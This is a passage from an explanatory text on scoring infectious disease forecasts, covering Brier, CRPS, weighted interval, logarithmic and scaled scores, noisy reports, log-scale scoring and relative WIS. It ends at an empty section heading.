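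A forecaster can have a better Brier score than another but a worse CRPS. If the outbreak threshold is 500 and the count turns out to be 100, consider one forecaster who gave a 70% chance of 100 cases and a 30% chance of 1,000, and another who gave an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of 100,000. The second has the better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.09, because she put less probability above the threshold. But her CRPS is worse, at 0.2² × 99,900 = 3,996 cases against 0.3² × 900 = 81 for the first. A threshold score can't distinguish 1,000 cases from 100,000 when both are above the threshold. In the study, more capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the growth, and incurred a large CRPS penalty when the growth stopped.

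The study is strong evidence that the two kinds of score can disagree, but weaker evidence that capable models are poor epidemic forecasters. A few extreme forecasts strongly influenced the results. In the measles test, some models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the best were around 400. Leaving out three Mistral models weakened the 16-week correlation from −0.40 to −0.20. The models were also given unlabelled numbers, which no health agency would do. Identifying a measles series as data on a communicable disease weakened the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08, and naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series changed its correlation from −0.49 to +0.39.

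Merrill and colleagues recommend either a score that covers the whole distribution or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Their measles results favour the whole-distribution score, because Brier scores at thresholds up to the 90th percentile of outcomes did not reveal the problem. An evaluator using Brier scores would need thresholds far above the usual range of counts, at levels that some forecasts reach but almost no outbreaks do.

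## Scores for forecasts that state their uncertainty

Suppose two teams, Narrow and Wide, both forecast 50 cases for next week, and the region then reports 110. Narrow had given a 90% chance of between 45 and 55 cases, and Wide had given the same chance of between 20 and 100. If each case needs a bed, a hospital that prepared for 100 cases, the top of Wide's range, is 10 beds short, and one that prepared for 55, the top of Narrow's, is 55 short.

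Both teams have an MAE and RMSE of 60 cases because these measures use only the central number. Correlation does not use the ranges either, and AUC uses only the order of the risk scores. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* notes more generally that measures of error do not account for how confident a forecast was.

### What makes a score proper

A simple check on a team's ranges is coverage, the share of reported counts that fall inside an interval of a stated level. A 90% interval should have a coverage of 90%. But worthless forecasts can also have good coverage. A team could achieve exactly 90% by forecasting "between zero and the whole population" in nine weeks out of ten and an impossible range in the tenth.

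A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives forecasters no incentive to report a forecast that differs from what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. If a forecaster believes that the count will follow some distribution F, her expected score for any forecast is the average score it would receive if F were right. The rule is proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than F, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

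A proper score favors honest forecasts on average, but in a single week a reckless forecast can beat an honest one by luck under any scoring rule. There are many proper scores, and they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently.

### Building the weighted interval score

The interval score is a proper score for one prediction interval. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the interval, y the reported count, and 1 − α the stated level, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.1 for a 90% interval. The score is the sum of three terms, and lower is better:

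- the width of the interval, u − l
- a penalty for predicting too high, (2/α) × (l − y), if the count is below the interval
- a penalty for predicting too low, (2/α) × (y − u), if the count is above it

Wide's 50% interval ran from 40 to 60, a width of 20. A count of 110 is 50 above the top of that interval, so the penalty is 4 × 50 = 200 and the score is 220. The 90% interval has a width of 80 and a penalty of 20 × 10 = 200, so it scores 280.

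The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one case adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 20 if the count turns out higher. This improves the forecaster's expected score as long as she thinks the chance of a higher count is above 5%. Her best choice for the upper end is where that chance is exactly 5%, which is where the upper end of a central 90% interval belongs. The lower end works the same way.

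Forecast hubs collect many intervals and a median, and WIS combines them. With K intervals and a median m, the formula is:

WIS = (½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score) / (K + ½)

For Wide, the median contributes ½ × 60 = 30, the 50% interval contributes 0.25 × 220 = 55, and the 90% interval contributes 0.05 × 280 = 14. These add up to 99, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 39.6, below the absolute error of 60.

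*Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025), a guide to a widely used scoring package, uses the names dispersion, overprediction and underprediction for the three components of WIS. The table splits both teams' scores into these components for three possible counts and includes the median's error in the penalties for overprediction and underprediction. Narrow's 50% interval ran from 48 to 52.

| Forecast | Reported count | Dispersion | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS | Absolute error |
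|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 10 | 3.6 | 24.0 | 0 | 27.6 | 40 |
| Narrow | 10 | 0.6 | 37.2 | 0 | 37.8 | 40 |
| Wide | 52 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Narrow | 52 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Wide | 110 | 3.6 | 0 | 36.0 | 39.6 | 60 |
| Narrow | 110 | 0.6 | 0 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 60 |

Narrow scores 3 points better than Wide when the count is 52 and 18.2 points worse when it is 110. If those were the only possible counts, 52 would have to be at least six times as likely as 110 for Narrow to have the better average score. Wide receives a small penalty every week for the width of its intervals, even when its median is exactly right.

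### From absolute error to CRPS

WIS equals absolute error when a team gives only a median, because K is then zero and the formula becomes ½ × |y − m| / ½. The two are also equal for a team that submits 50 for every quantile. Its intervals have no width, and the weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α, so each interval contributes |y − 50|. With two intervals and a count of 110, its WIS is (30 + 60 + 60) / 2.5 = 60. A single table can therefore include both MAE and WIS.

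Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, introduced epidemiologists to WIS as the US COVID-19 hub was preparing to use it. They did not present it as new. Statisticians had proposed similar interval scores by about 1970, and an energy forecasting competition in 2014 scored forecasts by half their WIS. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasts based on wastewater data, calls WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

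WIS also equals the average of the penalties on a forecast's individual quantiles, called quantile scores. For a quantile q at level τ, the score is 2τ(y − q) when the count y is above q and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise. Wide's quantiles at levels of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% were 20, 40, 50, 60 and 100. With a count of 110, their scores are 9, 35, 60, 75 and 19, which again average 39.6.

Averaging over more and more evenly spaced levels leads to CRPS, the total of the Brier scores at every threshold. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the count will be at most x, CRPS is the area under the squared gap between F(x) and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the reported count:

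CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Unlike MAE, the CRPS lets a team state the chance of each outcome and rewards it for stating the true chances. In the region with a 60% chance of 0 cases and a 40% chance of 50, a forecast that states exactly those chances has an F(x) of 0.6 everywhere between 0 and 50. Its CRPS is 50 × 0.4² = 8 if no cases follow and 50 × 0.6² = 18 if 50 follow, so its expected score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 18 = 12. The best single number, 0, had an expected absolute error of 20. A team that understates the risk of 50 cases as 20% has an expected CRPS of 14, which is worse than the 12 it would expect from stating the true risk.

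WIS closely approximates CRPS with the 23 quantiles that the hubs collect. Bracher and colleagues calculated average scores for 26 models from the 2016–17 FluSight challenge and found almost perfect agreement between the two scores. The match isn't exact, because the hub format includes extra quantiles near the two ends, which gives the tails slightly more weight.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the observed count. A forecast that assigned it 30% scores ln(0.3) = −1.20, and one that assigned it 60% scores −0.51. Higher is better in this form, though many papers reverse the sign. The score is strictly proper, but it does not reward probability assigned to nearby counts. If the observed count is 110, a high probability for 109 does not raise the score.

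Bracher and colleagues show how this can reverse a ranking. Their two forecasts, here called Low and High, are negative binomial distributions, a common choice for case counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows. The reported count is 190, far higher than expected under either forecast.

| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% quantile | Log score at 190 | WIS at 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
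| Low | 60 | 31.0 | 118 | −9.37 | 105.3 |
| High | 80 | 26.8 | 128 | −9.69 | 88.9 |

The WIS values come from *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), because the original article misprinted them as 103.9 and 87.8. With either pair of values, High has the better WIS because its quantiles are closer to 190. Low has the better log score because it has the longer tail and gave 190 cases a probability of about 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 16,000 for High.

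For hospital planning, WIS is more useful here than the log score. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would be 72 beds short with Low and 62 short with High, and the difference between two very small probabilities would not help it plan. The log score is more suitable when a single badly misjudged forecast would be very harmful, or when researchers want to know which model best explains the data.

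The log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Bosse gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who says 85% scores 0.072 worse on average than one who says 70%, while a forecaster who says 55% scores only 0.047 worse. The Brier score penalizes both by about 0.0225. Two of the 26 influenza models had fairly accurate central forecasts but very thin tails, and they did well on WIS but exceptionally badly on the log score. All the scores ranked the same three models best, however, so the choice of score mattered most for models with a specific defect.

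If a forecast gives zero probability to the count that occurs, its log score is minus infinity, and one such week would make the season's average minus infinity too. The FluSight organizers therefore set a floor of −10. Bracher and colleagues point out that this floor makes the score improper. A forecaster has no reason to give any probability to an outcome she considers less likely than about 1 in 22,000, because if it occurred she would score −10 whether she had given it her true probability or zero.

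The log score also needs a probability for every possible count, which quantiles don't supply. An evaluator could interpolate between quantiles but would have to guess the shape of the tails beyond the 98% interval. With more than 50 states and territories, about one count a week would fall outside that interval even for a perfectly calibrated model, and those counts have the largest effect on the average score.

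### CDC's credit for near misses

Until the 2018–19 season, FluSight used a more lenient version of the log score that also counted probability assigned close to the outcome. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, an early set of rules, gives the example of a forecast with a 20% chance that the flu season starts in week 44, 30% for week 45 and 10% for week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the forecast gets credit for all three weeks, scoring ln(0.6) instead of ln(0.3). For the weekly share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness, later rules counted all the probability within half a percentage point of the reported value.

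There were sensible reasons for the rule. An error of one week in forecasting the peak hardly matters to a health department, and small data revisions had little effect on the scores. But *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows that the rule was improper. For example, a forecaster may be sure that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5 and consider all three equally likely. If she reports those probabilities, her expected score is −0.270, but if she claims to be certain of week 4, she scores 0, the maximum, whichever of the three weeks turns out to be the peak.

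The dishonest forecast with the best expected score can even rule out the outcome that the forecaster thinks most likely. Suppose she believes the peak has a one in three chance of falling in week 4 and a one in six chance of falling in each of weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6. Her expected score is −0.637 if she reports these chances. It rises to −0.462 if she reports a 50% chance for week 3, a 50% chance for week 5 and none for week 4. Week 4 is next to both, so a peak then would still earn full credit.

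These tricks work because adding up the probabilities for neighbouring weeks amounts to blurring the forecast before applying the ordinary log score. A forecaster can improve her expected score by submitting a sharper forecast than the one she believes, chosen so that the blurring brings it back towards her real opinion.

Bracher then applied this strategy to national US forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17. The altered forecasts used no new information about influenza, but their average scores were better on all seven targets. For flu-like illness one week ahead, the average rose from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to raising the typical credited probability from 74% to 83%. Health officials could not have used some of the altered forecasts, which consisted of separate spikes with gaps between them.

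This proves only that the rule could be gamed. Bracher strongly doubts that any team did so deliberately, and worries more about modellers who tune their software to the official score and distort their forecasts without noticing. Lauer and colleagues think that an improper score is unlikely to change the ranking of models dramatically. From the 2019–20 season, CDC gave credit only for the range that contained the reported value. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (Turtle, Riley and colleagues, 2021) attributes this change to Bracher's criticism and the published reply to it.

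WIS does much of what CDC wanted from the old rule. It penalizes a near miss less than a distant one, and forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Across the 26 influenza models, its results agreed very closely with those of the forgiving log score.

### Coverage when the reports are noisy

Coverage is useful alongside a proper score because it shows whether a team's stated confidence is right, but it should not decide the ranking. Bracher and colleagues compared two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead influenza forecasts. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of the reported values and KCDE's covered all of them, so SARIMA was closer to the stated level. But KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. The two models' intervals were about equally wide, and SARIMA's missed more often.

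Noise in the reports lowers coverage even when a team has judged its uncertainty correctly. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, study a simple case in which the observed value is the true value plus independent normal noise. Suppose a surveillance system counts the right number of cases on average, and a team's error in forecasting true incidence is normal with standard deviation s.

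1. A correct 95% interval for true incidence extends 1.96s on each side of the forecast.
2. If the noise also has standard deviation s, the reported count misses the forecast by an amount with standard deviation √(s² + s²) = 1.41s.
3. The interval therefore extends only 1.96/1.41 = 1.39 standard deviations of that miss on each side.
4. A normal variable falls within 1.39 standard deviations of its mean about 83% of the time.

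| Noise relative to forecast error | Coverage of a 50% interval | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 95% |
| Half as large | 45% | 92% |
| Equal | 37% | 83% |
| Twice as large | 24% | 62% |

An evaluator who saw 83% coverage would probably call the team overconfident, even though its intervals for true incidence were exactly right. The team can restore 95% coverage of the reports by making its intervals 1.41 times as wide. This is correct in a hub, where the target is the reported count. But the wider intervals would cover true incidence 99.4% of the time, so anyone who used them to judge the real epidemic would overestimate the uncertainty.

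*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that noise generally makes a proper score favour more dispersed forecasts. The table gives the expected CRPS of two normal forecasts with the same correct centre, when the forecast error and the noise both have a standard deviation of 10 cases.

| Stated standard deviation | CRPS against true incidence | CRPS against reported counts |
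|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.64 | 8.18 |
| 14.1 | 5.84 | 7.98 |

The forecast that correctly describes true incidence scores better than the wider forecast when both are scored against true incidence, but worse when both are scored against reported counts. CRPS is still proper, because the wider forecast is the correct one for reported counts. Ferro adds that if data quality changes over time, a real improvement in the forecasts may also not show in the scores.

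To reward forecasts of true incidence, an evaluator can ask for those and add the noise to each forecast before calculating its CRPS. *Properization* (2018) shows that this approach is proper. In the example, the forecast with a standard deviation of 10 then scores 7.98 and the wider one 8.07, which restores the right order. The scores are still higher than they would be without noise, so they still can't be compared with scores from cleaner data. Naveau and Bessac instead average the score over all the true values that could have produced each report. Their corrected score varies less from week to week than Ferro's, but the evaluator must know how true values are distributed as well as how noisy the reports are.

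### What a single WIS value hides

Two forecasts can have the same WIS for opposite reasons. Wide scores 3.8 when the count is 51, and Narrow scores 3.8 when it is 56. Almost all of Wide's score is dispersion (3.6), while most of Narrow's is a penalty for predicting too low (3.2). Wide's team should tighten its intervals and Narrow's team should widen them, so comparisons need to include the three components and the coverage along with the total.

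In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues assessed calibration and interval width separately for their own weekly forecasts from the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Their model was better calibrated than two simpler ones, meaning that its stated probabilities matched events more closely, but its intervals widened faster as the forecast horizon grew. A single score would have combined this advantage and drawback into one number.

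Average coverage can also hide failures when forecasts matter most. If a model's 90% intervals contain the observed count in all 40 quiet weeks but in only 5 of 10 weeks of rapid growth, its overall coverage is still 90% (45 of 50). *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) splits the interval score to test whether intervals are reliable given the forecast issued, and suggests that WIS could be split similarly. A simpler precaution is to report coverage separately for weeks of growth and decline.

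*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) explains that the usual version of WIS weights all quantile levels equally so that it approximates CRPS. These weights do not come from any health decision, and a particular decision may depend on just one level. Suppose a hospital pays C to prepare each bed and loses L for each patient left without one. Another bed is worth preparing while the chance of needing it is above C/L, so the best number of beds is the quantile at level 1 − C/L. If L is 20 times C, only the 95% quantile matters to this hospital, and the model with the best WIS may forecast that quantile poorly.

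WIS also scores each week separately. Accurate intervals for each of four weeks don't show how high the largest weekly value will be, which a hospital needs to know to plan for its busiest week. Averaging scores over several horizons can also mislead, because scores at long horizons vary more and can dominate the average, particularly for cumulative counts. Bracher and colleagues advise looking at each horizon separately.

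WIS is measured in cases, so it depends on scale in the same way as MAE. If all of Wide's quantiles and the reported count were ten times as large, its WIS would be 396 instead of 39.6. Large states and busy weeks therefore have the most influence on an average over US states. Suppose a model has a WIS of 100 in California and 5 in Wyoming. Doubling its score in Wyoming would raise the average only as much as a 5% increase in California. Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting, arguing that a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 follow deserves a larger penalty than a forecast of 2 when 4 follow. The weighting is reasonable for an agency concerned with the national toll, but it is a poor way to find the model that works best in most states. Evaluators with that aim use log-scale scores or relative WIS.

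## Putting regions of different size on one scale

Equally good forecasts can have very different errors if one region has more cases than another. Suppose the counts in two regions follow Poisson distributions with means of 25 and 2,500, and a forecaster knows both means exactly, so nobody could do better in either region. The standard deviations are 5 and 50 cases. A roughly normal count is on average 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so her expected absolute error is about 4 cases in the small region and 40 in the large one. By MAE, her forecasts for the large region look ten times worse. If an evaluator first takes natural logarithms of the forecasts and counts, the expected errors are about 0.16 and 0.016, and her forecasts for the small region look ten times worse.

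Converting counts to rates doesn't put regions of different size on one scale. If the expected rate is 25 cases per 100,000 people in both a small region and a large one, a forecaster's errors could still be 4 per 100,000 in the small region and 0.4 per 100,000 in the large one.

In *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) use the term "naïve scaling trap" for mistaking a difference in size between groups for a difference in forecast quality. Using daily sales counts from a retail forecasting competition, they constructed forecasts that were equally good for every department. Products in one food department sold 2.45 units a day on average, and those in one hobby department sold 0.32. The food forecasts looked worse by MAE (0.90, against 0.24 for hobbies), but the hobby forecasts looked worse once the MAE was divided by average sales (77%, against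 37% for food).

One way to compare regions of different size is to group forecasts by predicted value and compare each group's error with the lowest error that Poisson noise allows. An error of 70% is excellent for an expected count of 1, while 20% is disappointing for an expected count of 100, where the minimum is about 8%. The groups must be based on the forecast rather than the later count, because selecting forecasts by their outcome biases the comparison. The method is harder to use for outbreaks than for grocery sales because uncertainty about growth usually raises the lowest achievable error above the Poisson minimum by an unknown amount.

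Comparing two models on the same regions is safer than comparing them on different ones, because region size then affects both models' scores. But an average over regions still depends on how much weight each region gets.

### Square roots and logarithms

Evaluators can transform both the forecasts and the counts before scoring, so that errors in large and small regions are similar in size. The right transformation depends on how fast the errors grow with the count. Let the count Y have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let g be the transformation.

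1. If Y stays fairly close to μ, then g(Y) − g(μ) is approximately g′(μ) × (Y − μ), where g′ is the slope of g.
2. The transformed count therefore has a standard deviation of about g′(μ) × σ.
3. For the square root this is σ / (2√μ), and for the natural logarithm it is σ / μ.

A Poisson count with mean μ has standard deviation σ = √μ, so its square root has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever the mean. The logarithm equalises scores when σ is a fixed percentage of the mean, which is roughly the case when growth is the main uncertainty. For example, a forecast that cases will rise by 10% to 30% means 10 to 30 extra cases in a region with 100 now, and 1,000 to 3,000 in a region with 10,000.

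The table shows approximate standard deviations for Poisson counts and for counts with extra variation, where the variance is μ + μ²/10. A forecaster who knows the distribution exactly has an expected score roughly proportional to these standard deviations.

| Type of count | Scale | Mean of 25 | Mean of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Cases | 5 | 50 |
| Poisson | Square root | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poisson | Logarithm | 0.20 | 0.02 |
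| Extra variation | Cases | 9.4 | 792 |
| Extra variation | Square root | 0.94 | 7.9 |
| Extra variation | Logarithm | 0.37 | 0.32 |

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) tested whether the square root or the logarithm better suits real forecasts. They modelled the weighted interval score (WIS) of the European COVID-19 hub's ensemble as proportional to the predicted median raised to a power β, where 0.5 would favour the square root and 1 the logarithm. For cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, β was between 0.83 and 0.89, so the logarithm fitted better but corrected slightly too much. The expected scores for forecasts of 10 and 100,000 cases differed by a factor of about 2 on the log scale and more than 10 on the square-root scale.

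This result describes one ensemble's errors, which may not be the smallest possible. For example, if the ensemble was unusually poor in small countries, β would be lower than for an ideal forecaster.

### The case for the log scale

Bosse and colleagues also argue for the logarithm because it measures relative error. For a forecast f and a count y, the absolute error after taking logarithms is |ln f − ln y|, or |ln(f/y)|. A forecast of 110 for a count of 100 has an error of 0.095, close to the ordinary percentage error of 10%. Forecasts of double and half the count both have an error of 0.69, whereas their percentage errors are 100% and 50%.

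The second argument for the log scale is that it scores the growth rate. If cases grow from y₀ at an average rate r for t weeks, the count will be y₀ × exp(rt). A forecaster who knows y₀ but predicts a rate of q has a log-scale error of t × |q − r|. Suppose a region has 1,000 cases and the true rate is 0.2 a week, which gives about 2,226 cases in four weeks. Predicting a rate of 0.1 gives a forecast about 730 cases too low, and predicting 0.3 gives one about 1,090 too high. Both forecasts miss the growth rate by 0.1, so both have a log-scale error of 0.4. Scoring in cases penalises the overestimate about 50% more heavily than the underestimate.

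The same transformation works for probabilistic forecasts. An evaluator takes the logarithm of every quantile and of the reported count before calculating WIS. The score stays proper because the logarithm preserves order, so a forecaster still gets her best expected score by reporting the quantiles she believes. Taking the logarithm of WIS itself doesn't keep the score proper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, this rewarded a forecaster for understating the spread of outcomes by about 10%.

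A log-scale score is not the same as the logarithmic score. Transforming the counts doesn't change the difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores.

### New rankings for European forecasts

Bosse and colleagues used both scales to score seven models from the European hub that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 countries between March 2021 and December 2022. On the scale of raw counts, the largest penalties for case forecasts came around peaks, when models predicted further growth although cases had already begun to fall. On the log scale, those errors mattered less, and failing to predict a new wave from a low level mattered more.

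For a single country and week, the two scales mostly ranked the models similarly. The rankings changed considerably once the researchers averaged over countries and weeks, so most of the change came from how much each target counted in the average. The hub's ensemble stayed first on both scales. Among the case forecasts, the ILM-EKF model improved most on the log scale because it had often overshot, and the log scale penalizes overshooting less. The baseline did much worse on the log scale because its intervals often included zero.

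An interval that includes zero is extremely wide in relative terms. If we add 1 to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, an interval from 0 to 20 cases has a width of ln(21/1) = 3.04, while one from 1,000 to 1,500 has a width of ln(1,501/1,001) = 0.41. The first interval therefore has more than seven times the width penalty of the second, even though it spans only 20 cases rather than 500.

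The comparison used cleaner data than a hub's usual evaluation. The researchers left out about 13% of the observations, nearly all of which the hub had flagged as anomalies. They also removed a few absurd forecasts, fewer than 0.2% of any model's total, but note that an evaluation should normally keep such forecasts.

### Objections to the log scale

The main objection to log-scale scores is that they give tiny counts too much weight. With 1 added to every number, forecasting 3 cases when 1 occurs gives an error of ln(4/2) = 0.69, the same as forecasting 2,001 cases when 1,000 occur. Few health departments would consider the two mistakes equally serious. Bosse and colleagues reply that a decision-maker may care most about the moment when low numbers start to rise, which has little effect on scores measured in cases. That is a good reason to calculate log-scale scores, but many small counts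 change unpredictably by two or three cases.

The added constant is also arbitrary, and its size can determine which of two forecasts scores worse. This can happen, for example, when one forecaster predicts 4 cases and none occur, while another predicts 2,000 and 1,000 occur.

| Constant added | Error for 4 against 0 | Error for 2,000 against 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.29 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
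| 10 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

In the European data, a constant of 0.001 gave the smallest countries the most weight, while a constant ten times the median count gave weights close to those of untransformed scores. Bosse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the constant makes little difference to counts more than five times its size. An evaluator can therefore choose the constant by deciding how small a count must be before its relative error stops mattering, and should do so before seeing how the models rank.

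A log-scale score also doesn't measure error in units a hospital can use directly, such as beds. An error of 0.69 means the forecast was off by a factor of two, which could be a difference of two beds or a thousand.

Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, propose a scale based on beds. They divide each error by the largest error a hospital could correct in time, and cap the result at 1. If a hospital can add or remove two beds a day, its limit for a seven-day forecast is 14 beds. A miss of 7 beds scores 0.5, and a miss of 14 or 40 scores 1. They applied a version for prediction intervals to 42 Maryland hospitals with 30 to 919 beds. Forecasts 14 days ahead often scored better than those two days ahead, despite wider intervals, because the hospitals had more time to adjust.

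The limit is hard to estimate. Marshall and colleagues used the average daily change in each hospital's COVID-19 capacity, which reflects what the hospital did, not the most it could have done. The score is also improper, so they recommend it only for judging in hindsight how useful forecasts were and warn against using it to run a competition.

The log scale can still provide a second score despite these objections. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting it beside the score measured in cases, and mention that an agency could also add the two scores together with weights it chooses.

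### Percentage errors and scaled errors

Percentage error is an older way to make regions comparable. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of |f − y| / y, where f is the forecast and y is the observed count. It is undefined when y is zero, which is common in outbreak data. It also favours low forecasts, because the error is at most 100% when a forecast is too low but has no limit when it is too high. Suppose a count is equally likely to be 50 or 200. The expected percentage error is 37.5% for a forecast of 50 and 150% for a forecast of 200, so MAPE rewards a team for predicting the smaller outbreak even though both are equally likely.

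The symmetric version (SMAPE) divides by the average of the forecast and the count:

SMAPE = 100% × (1/n) × Σ 2|f − y| / (|f| + |y|)

Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) can't exceed 200%, but it handles zero counts poorly. When the observed count is zero, every forecast above zero scores 200%, whether it was for 1 case or 1,000. A correct forecast of zero gives 0/0, so its score is undefined.

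The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecast's MAE by the average change from one period to the next in the training data, rather than by the count. If weekly cases changed by 5 on average during training and the forecasts miss by 10, MASE is 2. The unit cancels, so MASE can be compared across regions of different size. MASE is undefined if the training counts never change, as in a region that had no cases at all.

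Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems in *EpiCastBench*, which tested 15 forecasting models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases. They couldn't report SMAPE for a dengue dataset from Malaysia, or MASE for medium- and long-term forecasts of COVID-19 in Chile and Canada. In the Chilean data, 71% of the daily counts were zero. They attribute the missing scores to zeros in the test period. That explains the missing SMAPE scores, but their formula for MASE takes its denominator from the training period, so constant training counts in some regions are a more likely cause of the missing MASE scores.

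A denominator close to zero can be worse than one equal to zero, because it still produces a number. In short-term dengue forecasts for Taiwan, the neural network N-BEATS had a MASE of 4,175, while the best model had 0.15. Panja and colleagues averaged MASE over the 21 Taiwanese series with equal weight. If 20 series have a MASE of 1 and one has a MASE of 4,000, the average is 191, so a place with almost no dengue in the training data can determine a model's score for the whole country.

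A model can also have a MASE above 1 and still be more accurate than persistence in the test period, because MASE divides the model's error by persistence's error in the training period. Suppose cases changed by 2 a week during a quiet training period and by 40 a week in the outbreak that followed. A model that misses by 20 cases has a MASE of 10, although repeating the last count would have missed by 40. Dividing by the baseline's error in the test weeks avoids this problem.

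### Relative WIS

McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, used the simplest ratio of this kind, dividing the WIS of each forecast by the WIS of a random walk, a probabilistic persistence baseline, for the same target and horizon. The combined human forecasts scored better than the random walk at horizons of two to eight weeks but worse at one week.

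Hubs need a more elaborate ratio because teams skip weeks and regions. A team that forecasts only in quiet periods will have a low average WIS even if it has no skill. The hubs' version of relative WIS therefore compares two models only on forecasts that both submitted. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) defines it as follows for M models.

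1. For models i and j, take the regions and dates that both forecast, and divide the mean WIS of i by the mean WIS of j. Call this ratio θᵢⱼ.
2. Multiply model i's ratios against all M models, including a ratio of 1 against itself, and take the M-th root. This geometric mean is θᵢ.
3. Divide θᵢ by the baseline's own geometric mean. The baseline then has a relative WIS of 1, and lower is better.

A geometric mean suits ratios because doubling and halving cancel out. A model with twice the WIS of one rival and half the WIS of another gets √(2 × 0.5) = 1, whereas the ordinary average would be 1.25. Ray and colleagues found that using the ordinary average changed the results very little.

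If every model submits every forecast, a model's relative WIS depends only on its own scores and the baseline's. If Sᵢ is the mean WIS of model i, then θᵢ is Sᵢ divided by the geometric mean of all the models' S values. The baseline's θ has the same divisor, so relative WIS is Sᵢ divided by the baseline's S. When forecasts are missing, the divisors differ, and relative WIS also depends on which other models entered.

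The next table gives an invented example with equal numbers of quiet and surge weeks. Calm is best in quiet weeks, Peak is best in surges, and Part-time forecasts only quiet weeks.

| Model | WIS, quiet weeks | WIS, surge weeks | Mean WIS | Relative WIS before Part-time joins | Relative WIS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 6 | 84 | 45 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Peak | 12 | 76 | 44 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
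| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| Part-time | 8 | none | 8 | | 0.78 |

Mean WIS makes Part-time look more than five times as good as Calm and Peak. Relative WIS removes most of this false advantage. But adding Part-time to the comparison also moves Calm ahead of Peak, although their forecasts are unchanged. This happens because every comparison with Part-time uses only quiet weeks, which gives those weeks more weight in every model's score.

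Relative WIS also can't show how a model would have done on the forecasts it skipped. Part-time's 0.78 is better than Peak's 0.89, but nobody knows whether Part-time would have forecast a surge well. Pairwise comparison is fair to a team that joined late or had a computer failure, but it overrates one that skips forecasts when it expects to do badly. Evaluators should therefore report the share of forecasts that each team submitted and require a minimum.

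The method also works for other scores. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) applies the same steps to Brier scores for the estimated shares of virus variants.

### The effect of the baseline

Relative WIS depends on the baseline, and evaluators choose different ones. Ray and colleagues used a random walk, while *EpiFlow* used ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its past values. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* notes that its choice of baseline affected the scores and that the best choice isn't obvious.

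With complete data and one overall ratio per model, changing the baseline multiplies every model's value by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. However, *Mind the Baseline* found that some baselines produced substantially different rankings. Taking the arithmetic mean of regional ratios can cause this. Suppose model A has a WIS of 10 in the first region and 20 in the second, and model B has 20 and 10. Against a baseline with 20 and 40, A's ratios average 0.5 and B's average 0.625, so A ranks first. Against a baseline with 40 and 20, the averages swap and B ranks first. Geometric means avoid this reversal because A and B tie against either baseline.

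Relative WIS has no unit, but it still gives more weight to regions with larger WIS values, because the usual calculation averages WIS over all regions before taking the ratio. Suppose a model has a WIS of 90 in a large region where the baseline has 100, and 10 in a small region where the baseline has 5. The overall ratio is 100/105 = 0.95, slightly better than the baseline, even though the model's WIS in the small region is twice the baseline's. Calculating relative WIS separately for each region gives 0.9 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1.34. An evaluator who wants a model that works in most regions needs the second calculation.

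### Losing to the last value

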